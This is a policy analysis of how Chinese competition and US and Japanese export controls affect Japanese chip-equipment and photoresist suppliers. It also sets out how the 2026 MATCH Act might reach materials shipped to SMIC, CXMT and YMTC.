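Both percentages come from Nikkei's reporting on the same companies, year and total, so they measure the same fall. A 12% fall implies sales of about ¥1.67 trillion in the previous year, and a 10% fall about ¥1.63 trillion. Nikkei Asia most likely rounded 12% to 10% in its headline, although it did not say so. The 12% figure is the better one to use because it appears alongside the total, and both Xinzhixun and Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, give only that figure.

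Front-end toolmakers accounted for the decline. Combined sales at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric fell by nearly 20%. Advantest, which makes testing equipment, sold about 20% more, and Disco, which makes machines for cutting wafers, sold nearly 10% more.

Chinese competition could account for a fall of this size. China spent about $49 billion on tools in both 2024 and 2025. MIR's front-end share rose by almost three percentage points a year on average. If that rise applied to the whole market, it would move about $1.4 billion a year to Chinese suppliers. The Japanese companies lost about $1.2 billion. But other foreign companies would have lost business too, so this comparison is at most a check that the numbers are plausible.

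The starting point was also unusually high, because Chinese fabs had been stockpiling foreign machines. Allen notes that in July 2024 the chief executives of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. Some of the later fall was therefore due to the end of stockpiling.

Tokyo Electron's figures overstate the change for a different reason. China's share of its sales fell from 50% in April–June 2024 to 27% in January–March 2026, according to *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That share also falls when customers elsewhere buy more, as they did during the AI chip boom. The article quotes a Chinese analyst who calls the decline proof that Japan's controls have backfired, but it mentions neither the earlier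 stockpiling nor the growth in sales elsewhere.

American toolmakers did better, even though they faced tighter restrictions. Figures in Xinzhixun imply that Applied Materials' sales in China rose by about 20% in the three months to April 2026, while KLA's rose by about 3% in the three months to March. If Chinese fabs were replacing foreign tools mainly because of export controls, the American companies should have lost the most sales. They may have kept their sales because their machines are harder to replace.

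Customs data can understate how much China buys from American toolmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that direct Chinese imports of American tools fell by over 34% in 2025, to $2 billion. But the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, much of it from machines they shipped from Singapore and Malaysia.

### Whether controls accelerated substitution

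Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 US rules, concludes that US controls had accelerated China's campaign to replace foreign technology. William Reinsch and colleagues made a similar case at CSIS in November 2024. Rhodium Group notes that combined sales at China's five largest listed front-end toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters, a period that began around the time of the October 2022 rules. It expected the new rules to make the campaign even more urgent and better funded.

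Rhodium Group described the controls as a bet that Washington could slow Chinese production of advanced chips and gain time, provided Japan and the Netherlands cooperated. It did not conclude that the United States should give them up. A control can speed up Chinese toolmakers' progress and still leave Chinese fabs worse off for years.

Allen replies that China had set out to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 industrial programme set targets of 50% Chinese tools for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm by 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

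Allen also argues that China made its greatest progress where there were no controls. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, and it built a strong electric car industry with help from foreign companies such as Tesla. In the chip industry, Bernstein found in September 2024 that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for both tools, which the allies restricted, and materials, which they mostly did not.

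Research spending at eight publicly traded Chinese toolmakers also gives Allen some support. It grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the early American measures made Chinese companies want domestic tools but didn't stop foreign experts and component makers from helping to build them. The 2022 and 2023 rules cut off much of that help.

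Neither side's evidence establishes causation. Rhodium Group's sales figures do not show how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown without controls, since Chinese fabs were undergoing a huge expansion at the same time. In Allen's comparison, governments chose to control chokepoints because China cannot make them, so China would probably progress more slowly in those products even if controls helped its suppliers. Solar cells are also much easier to make than advanced chips.

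Allen accepts that controls increased the desire for domestic tools, and disputes only that this desire was enough to speed up progress. Rhodium Group left open whether the December 2024 rules would slow China's campaign or speed it up. The disagreement is mainly about how much a guaranteed market helps a Chinese supplier that has lost access to foreign parts and advice.

### Why tools and materials are hard to compare

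Comparing tools with photoresist, which the allies spared, does not cleanly test whether controls speed Chinese substitution, because the allies restricted only some tools. Allen found in 2024 that Chinese tools were still used almost entirely for older chips, and Chinese fabs could legally import many foreign tools for that purpose. A rise in the Chinese share of all tools therefore includes both types that fabs could no longer buy abroad and types that they still could.

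Chinese government support for toolmakers also grew over the same period as the controls. According to Fuller, China's national chip fund spent most of its first round on fabs but gave substantial sums to toolmakers in its second. In August 2020 the government added tax breaks for toolmakers. TrendForce reports that fabs must now buy more than half of the equipment for new lines from Chinese suppliers, a share expected to rise to around 70% for older processes by 2027. Fabs that follow this rule would buy more Chinese tools even without export controls.

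Support for materials also increased, though apparently later. TrendForce reported in late 2025 that Beijing was steering the fund's second phase towards photoresist and other key materials, and pressing fabs to favour qualified Chinese suppliers. Photoresist takes a long time to qualify, so the results may not yet appear in market shares. Part of the gap between tools and photoresist could reflect the order in which Beijing funded them.

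The third complication is technical difficulty. A toolmaker can start with a simple machine for an undemanding step and work up to harder ones, as etching companies did, but an ArF immersion resist has to meet strict requirements from its first commercial wafer. South Korea's experience after 2019 also suggests that photoresist is harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. Even identical controls on tools and photoresist would therefore probably have produced different results.

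### Replacing materials for fear of a ban

YMTC's behaviour is evidence that Chinese fabs may stop buying foreign products while they still can, contrary to what the argument for leaving materials on sale assumes. In 2019, expecting American controls, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. Allen notes that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at that point.

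Something similar is happening in photoresist. A fund backed by YMTC put 40 million yuan into Hengkun, a Chinese maker of photoresist and other materials, according to TrendForce. Hengkun then raised about 1 billion yuan on the stock market, partly to expand its KrF and ArF production. Huawei's investment arm had put 300 million yuan into another supplier, Xuzhou B&C Chemical, in 2021. Founder Securities reports that leading Chinese makers of logic and memory chips are now adjusting their processes to suit domestic resist.

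That last step matters most because it removes part of foreign suppliers' protection. Normally a resist maker adapts its product to the fab. If the fab also adapts to the resist, a weaker resist can be good enough, and the fab has less reason to return to the Japanese product later.

The dispute between China and Japan has probably strengthened these efforts. DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance* links them to the trade measures of early 2026, which included the investigation that led to duties on Japanese dichlorosilane. 中财网 claims that Japan has reviewed ArF and EUV resist exports case by case since late 2025, with each review taking up to 90 days. Japan has published no such change for ArF resist, but a fab that believes the claim has the same reason to look for a Chinese supplier as one facing a real restriction.

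Controls on tools may have contributed to this fear, since a fab that loses access to foreign machines can reasonably wonder whether chemicals will be next. If so, the allies are already causing some of the faster substitution that a photoresist ban would cause, without getting the ban's immediate effect on Chinese production. But the fear of a ban puts less pressure on fabs to switch than a ban would. As long as Japanese resist keeps arriving, a fab can test a Chinese one on its easier layers and reject it if yields fall. The very low ArF share suggests that most fabs still work this way.

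### What better data would show

The clearest test would compare similar tools on either side of a control limit, such as a listed deposition tool and an unlisted one for older chips. It would require data on Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on each type of tool, at the same fabs, for each year from about 2018.

If controls speed substitution, the Chinese share should rise faster for listed tools than for unlisted ones after the control. Suppose it rose from 5% to 30% for listed tools and from 15% to 30% for unlisted ones. The control might then explain the extra 10 percentage points. If both rose by 15 points, the control would have added little, and subsidies or a general fear of controls would be the likelier cause.

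The nationality of the suppliers that lost business could help separate those two causes. Before 2023, fabs that feared American controls should have replaced American products first, as YMTC tried to do, while fabs following a government policy of buying Chinese should have replaced Japanese products as well. At Huahong, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron's share of etching purchases fell by 11.1 percentage points between 2021 and the first ten months of 2022, slightly more than the 9.2 points lost by the American company Lam Research. This is limited evidence for policy rather than fear, because it covers only one fab and one type of tool.

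The American end-use rule could help test whether controls speed Chinese substitution in materials, because it treats advanced Chinese fabs differently from the others. If advanced fabs replaced American chemicals with Chinese ones faster than other fabs did, that would support the claim that controls help Chinese suppliers. If they bought Japanese chemicals instead, that would show why a control by one country does little for either side. The purchasing data needed for this comparison are not public. The memory maker CXMT, for example, disclosed that it spent 1.4 billion yuan on photoresist in 2025, according to Newspim, but did not name its suppliers.

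The ArF resist market will provide some evidence over the next few years. If Chinese suppliers' share rises well above 10% by 2028 while Japanese resist remains on sale, restraint will not have preserved China's dependence. A share still near 1% would be harder to interpret, because Chinese suppliers might have lacked a guaranteed market or might not yet have been able to make a good enough product.

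## Bills and proposals that would reach materials

The MATCH Act, the main export-control bill before Congress, could stop allied companies from selling chemicals to SMIC and some other Chinese companies, although it does not name photoresist or any other process chemical. It could do this because one provision covers nearly everything that American export law can reach. Photoresist made in Japan may fall outside that law, so cutting off its supply would probably still require Japan's consent. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add the bill to the annual defence bill, over objections from the Netherlands and five other EU countries.

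### Tools, servicing and components

Since 2024, most proposals for tighter controls have dealt with tools that Chinese fabs can still buy, the maintenance of tools they already own, and the components that Chinese toolmakers import. In testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, for example, McGuire argued for country-wide tool controls and pointed to China's dependence on ASML for servicing.

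The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, follows the same approach and adds components. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. According to its statement of purpose, Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. Under later versions, officials would have to consider specific components as possible chokepoints, including electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, and the generators that power the plasma in etching tools.

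In 2021, Khan proposed using photoresist controls to reduce output at fabs that already have their machines. Restrictions on servicing would partly do the same, but more slowly, since a machine can run for months between service visits. They are easier to target, because an engineer visits a particular building. A government can stop maintenance at a 7 nm fab without affecting a 28 nm fab next door, and the older fab can't pass on its servicing as it could bottles of photoresist. Most of the cost would fall on toolmakers, which already deal with export licences.

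### The case for adding photoresist

Khan's brief is still the most explicit published argument for a photoresist control, and the only reported American request to Japan dates from 2024. Among the 2026 bills, the April versions came closest to the idea by including the word "materials".

Parts of the case for restricting resist have grown stronger since 2021. China has bought many more immersion machines, which it would keep under a ban on new sales, and Chinese companies still make very little of the resist those machines need. Fabs could not stockpile years' worth of resist because it spoils.

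Under the Senate version of the U.S. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a tool or component counts as a chokepoint unless a country of concern, such as China, makes enough of a comparable product to meet 75% of current demand from all such countries. The bill applies this test only to equipment and components. If it also covered materials, ArF immersion resist would easily qualify, and 300 mm wafers, polishing slurry and speciality gases probably would too. Chinese suppliers' shares of those markets are also far below 75%, though some Chinese factories may have unused capacity.

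A control on ArF immersion resist would also cost suppliers much less than a tool ban, since Chinese fabs spent only an estimated $140 million on the resist in 2024.

Other developments have weakened the case for a cutoff. It would do less damage once Chinese chipmakers have adapted their processes to domestic resist, and Japan has more reason to expect retaliation than it did in 2021. The old objection about fabs that make ordinary chips remains.

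### How the bill changed between April and June

Under all versions of the MATCH Act, American officials first identify the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese facilities to restrict, then ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally has not done so by a deadline, the United States must apply its own controls to that country's exports.

Baumgartner revised the House text twice. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 20 April, was a replacement text for the Foreign Affairs Committee. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 16 June, would add the measure to the defence bill.

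| | House bill, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April | Defence-bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Materials on the minimum list | Those that already need a licence | None named | None named |
| Chinese chipmakers covered as companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Huahong and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
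| Policy on licences for designated facilities | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Goods restricted at those facilities | Every "applicable item" | Every "applicable item" | Every "applicable item" |

The two later texts identify the three chipmakers by citing a 2022 law on government purchasing. They no longer cover Huawei and Huahong as companies, but any fab of theirs that makes advanced chips is still covered. All three versions exempt existing fabs whose owners are based outside China and the other countries of concern, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China.

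The April bill also covered any facility that a listed company had ever owned, and any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one. This provision would have applied to many of the linked fabs that Patel and colleagues described, but the later versions dropped it.

The April bill's reference to materials is hard to interpret. The bill required countrywide controls on a minimum list of items, including materials that already needed a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". If this meant only materials that already needed a licence for China, the bill would have covered products such as EUV resist, which Chinese fabs can hardly use.

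But North Korea is also a country of concern, and exporters need an American licence to send it ArF, KrF or i-line resist. Read literally, the clause would therefore have put all three grades on the minimum list, and the bill would have required officials to deny licences to send them anywhere in China. The sponsors probably did not intend such a drastic step, since the bill never mentions photoresist. The Senate version, which Senator Pete Ricketts introduced on 13 April with Senator Chuck Schumer among the cosponsors, has the same wording.

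The April substitute removed the word "materials" from this clause, and the June amendment dropped the clause. The June minimum list consists of equipment and components in existing American list entries. The few material-like products left on it, such as EUV mask blanks and pellicles, are ones that Chinese fabs do not need.

### How the bill could still cover chemicals

The minimum list matters for controls on the whole of China. For designated facilities, every version has a much broader rule that covers every "applicable item". The House texts define that term as "any item that is or can be made subject to the Export Administration Regulations", with no exception for chemicals, gases or wafers.

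It would change little for most American suppliers, who already need licences to sell to SMIC or to any advanced Chinese fab, but more for suppliers in allied countries. The June text also covers all facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, whatever they make, as long as the company was under American end-user or end-use controls on 1 January 2026. A chemical shipment to one of SMIC's 28 nm fabs would therefore face the same rule as a shipment to its 7 nm line. The text covers Chinese toolmakers' facilities too, so a lithography company could lose the foreign resist it uses to test its machines.

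Other parts of the amendment suggest that its sponsors were thinking about tools. Officials must send warning letters to foreign makers of chokepoint equipment and components, but not to chemical companies. The officials' annual reports to Congress must list equipment and facilities, but not materials.

The bill also defines an allied supplier country as one that produces chokepoint equipment or components. Japan clearly qualifies because of its toolmakers. A country that made photoresist but no such equipment or components would not qualify, and its exports would fall outside the part of the bill that extends American controls. The rule would therefore cover resist from JSR's joint venture in Belgium only if Belgium makes chokepoint equipment or components.

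### A Japanese photoresist order from SMIC

Suppose Congress enacts the June text on 31 December 2026 and SMIC then orders ArF immersion resist from a Japanese company for its 7 nm line. The following steps are one reading of the text. It is not yet law, so no agency or court has interpreted it.

The company can keep shipping at first. American officials have to start talks with Japan immediately, but Japan has until 28 August 2027 to act, or until late October if Washington grants the full extension. SMIC can stockpile resist in the meantime, but resist spoils, so a stockpile would delay the effects of a cutoff by months rather than years.

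In the talks, American officials must ask Japan to require licences for all applicable items going to designated facilities, with a presumption of denial. Japan has no such end-use control, but the bill allows any policy with the same practical effect. Japan could list ArF immersion resist, refuse licences only for designated Chinese fabs, and issue bulk licences to reduce paperwork for customers in other countries.

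If Japan adopts such a control, its own rules stop the resist shipments, and the United States does not need to claim jurisdiction over them. If Japan declines, American officials must put Japan on a list of noncompliant countries. The Secretary of Commerce must then "establish jurisdiction over" applicable items from Japan and prohibit their export to designated facilities. On paper, this prohibition is stricter than the presumption of denial the United States would have asked Japan to adopt, which leaves room for exceptions.

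The prohibition applies to photoresist only if it is an applicable item. The definition lists several specific grounds for qualifying, but the case for photoresist is weak on each.

| Ground for American jurisdiction | How it might apply | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled American content above 0% | The resist contains an American ingredient | The ingredient is not controlled, or the company replaces it |
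| American software or technology | The company used either to develop the resist | The company relied on its own research |
| A plant or major component based on American technology | The plant uses American production or testing equipment | The equipment is not essential, or its maker did not use American technology |
| Chips inside the product | None | Photoresist contains no chips |

Suppose a $1,000 bottle of resist contains $20 worth of American solvent. The American share is 2%, far below the usual 25% threshold. The House bill lowers that threshold to zero but counts only "controlled" content, which normally means an ingredient that would itself need a licence. An ordinary solvent probably would not need one for China. The Senate version leaves out the word "controlled", so the same $20 of solvent would be enough.

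A Japanese company could respond by buying its solvent elsewhere. The switch may be slow, because even a small change to a resist can force customers to test it again. But SMIC would have strong reason to cooperate, and both companies would have months before the deadline.

The United States has a better argument based on the equipment in the resist plant. A resist maker has to measure its product's purity and test how it prints, and some of the instruments may be American. If the company tests on an ASML machine, the machine's light source is probably American. The company could answer that a testing machine does not produce the resist and is not a major component of the plant. The outcome would depend on how BIS defined those terms in its regulations.

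American officials could also argue that the words "can be made subject" let BIS extend its rules to any foreign product with some American connection, however distant. The company would struggle to challenge this in court, because the bill adopts a section of a 2018 law that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. Japan's government would be a bigger obstacle, since the United States would need its help to inspect the plant, check the ingredients and trace the shipments.

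BIS could apply indirect pressure instead. The June text allows "other methods", so BIS might allow sales of American filters or instruments to the Japanese resist maker only if it does not supply SMIC. That could work without BIS claiming that the resist itself was American. But if the company refused, the restriction would also threaten the resist supply of Samsung, TSMC and Intel.

The definition also gives both governments a way to avoid the issue. The United States has to ask Japan for controls only on applicable items. If American officials decided that Japanese photoresist did not meet the definition, they could certify that Japan had complied while SMIC kept receiving it. Both later House texts make that easier, because neither directs officials to adopt controls that allied governments do not match in practice. I therefore expect the bill would affect Japanese photoresist only if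 Washington made it a priority in the talks.

### The defence bill and the opposition

On 17 July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that legislators were moving to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July included a provision on a chipmaking material, but it would restrict American purchases rather than exports to China. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the provision would stop the Pentagon from buying certain chips made in China on silicon carbide wafers. Its sponsor, Representative Darin LaHood, wanted to reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers. An export control on photoresist would instead exploit China's dependence on Japanese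 suppliers.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures, including the MATCH Act, for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, and that leaders planned to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill.

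The final version may differ from the June amendment. Faisal describes a version that gives allies 150 days to align their controls, as in the original bill, instead of the amendment's 240. If Congress enacted that version on 31 December 2026, Japan would have until 30 May 2027. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not face an outright ban. Faisal does not describe the rule on applicable items, so it is unclear whether the provision that could cover chemicals has survived.

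The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when it lobbied against it, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on Politico. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

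The European objections concern sovereignty and toolmakers. The Dutch legislator Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous for ASML", and Zeiss warned that it would disproportionately burden European technology companies. None of the objections Xinhua reports mention chemicals, although Germany has large chemical suppliers.

Japan's position is less clear because neither Xinhua nor Faisal reports a Japanese response to the bill, which would restrict Tokyo Electron as well as ASML. Japan's earlier conduct suggests it would prefer to write its own control list and avoid naming China. It might accept further controls on tools to keep its companies from being subject to American law, and say as little as possible about photoresist.

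### Three ways to control photoresist

A government that wanted to use photoresist against advanced Chinese chipmaking could add a grade of it to an export control list, ban sales to named companies, or threaten a cutoff without imposing one. The MATCH Act's rule on applicable items is closest to a ban on sales to named companies.

| Design | Cost to suppliers | Effect on older chips | Need for Japan's consent |
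|---|---|---|---|
| List of ArF immersion resist for all of China | Up to about $140 million a year | Severe, since 28 nm and 40 nm lines use it too | Essential |
| Ban on all resist for named companies | Possibly nearly $200 million a year from CXMT alone | Limited to those companies, but includes their older lines | Needed in practice, though American law might cover some resist |
| Threat held in reserve | Little at first | None unless Japan carries it out | Essential, and China has to believe it |

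Both cost estimates are rough. The figure for the list is the estimated Chinese market for one grade of photoresist in 2024, and an exemption for foreign-owned fabs would reduce it. The figure for the ban is what CXMT spent on all grades of photoresist in 2025, but some of that may have gone to Chinese suppliers, which would lose no sales.

Even so, the comparison shows that a ban on sales to a few companies could cost Japanese suppliers more than a list of controlled items that applies to all of China. A list can be limited to the resist grade that matters most for advanced chips, while a ban on every applicable item would also stop sales to those companies of i-line resist and KrF resist, which is the largest of these markets.

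A ban on named companies could combine both limits and cover only ArF immersion resist. This would cost suppliers less than a list would and spare the older fabs of every other Chinese company, but the government would have to rely on those companies not to resell their resist. The government could narrow the ban further to the buildings where SMIC makes advanced chips, but SMIC could then divert resist from its 28 nm fabs.

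The list would be easier to enforce than a ban on named companies, but it would do much more harm to ordinary chipmaking, and carmakers and electronics companies outside China would bear some of the loss. Japan could reduce the harm by approving licences for older fabs, but the list would then work much like a ban on named companies, with the same risk of resale.

Threatening to cut off supplies would avoid these costs as long as the threat worked. Japan or its allies could tell Beijing that they would stop supplying photoresist if China took a particular step, such as a full ban on rare earth exports. Tokyo would not need a new law, and Chinese fabs could not rely on stockpiles for long.

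Beijing might not believe the threat, because Japan did not restrict ArF resist when China banned some dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, and a cutoff would also stop Chinese fabs that supply Japanese companies. A public threat would also give Chinese fabs another reason to help domestic resist makers. Making the threat privately would reduce that incentive, but only if neither government leaked it.
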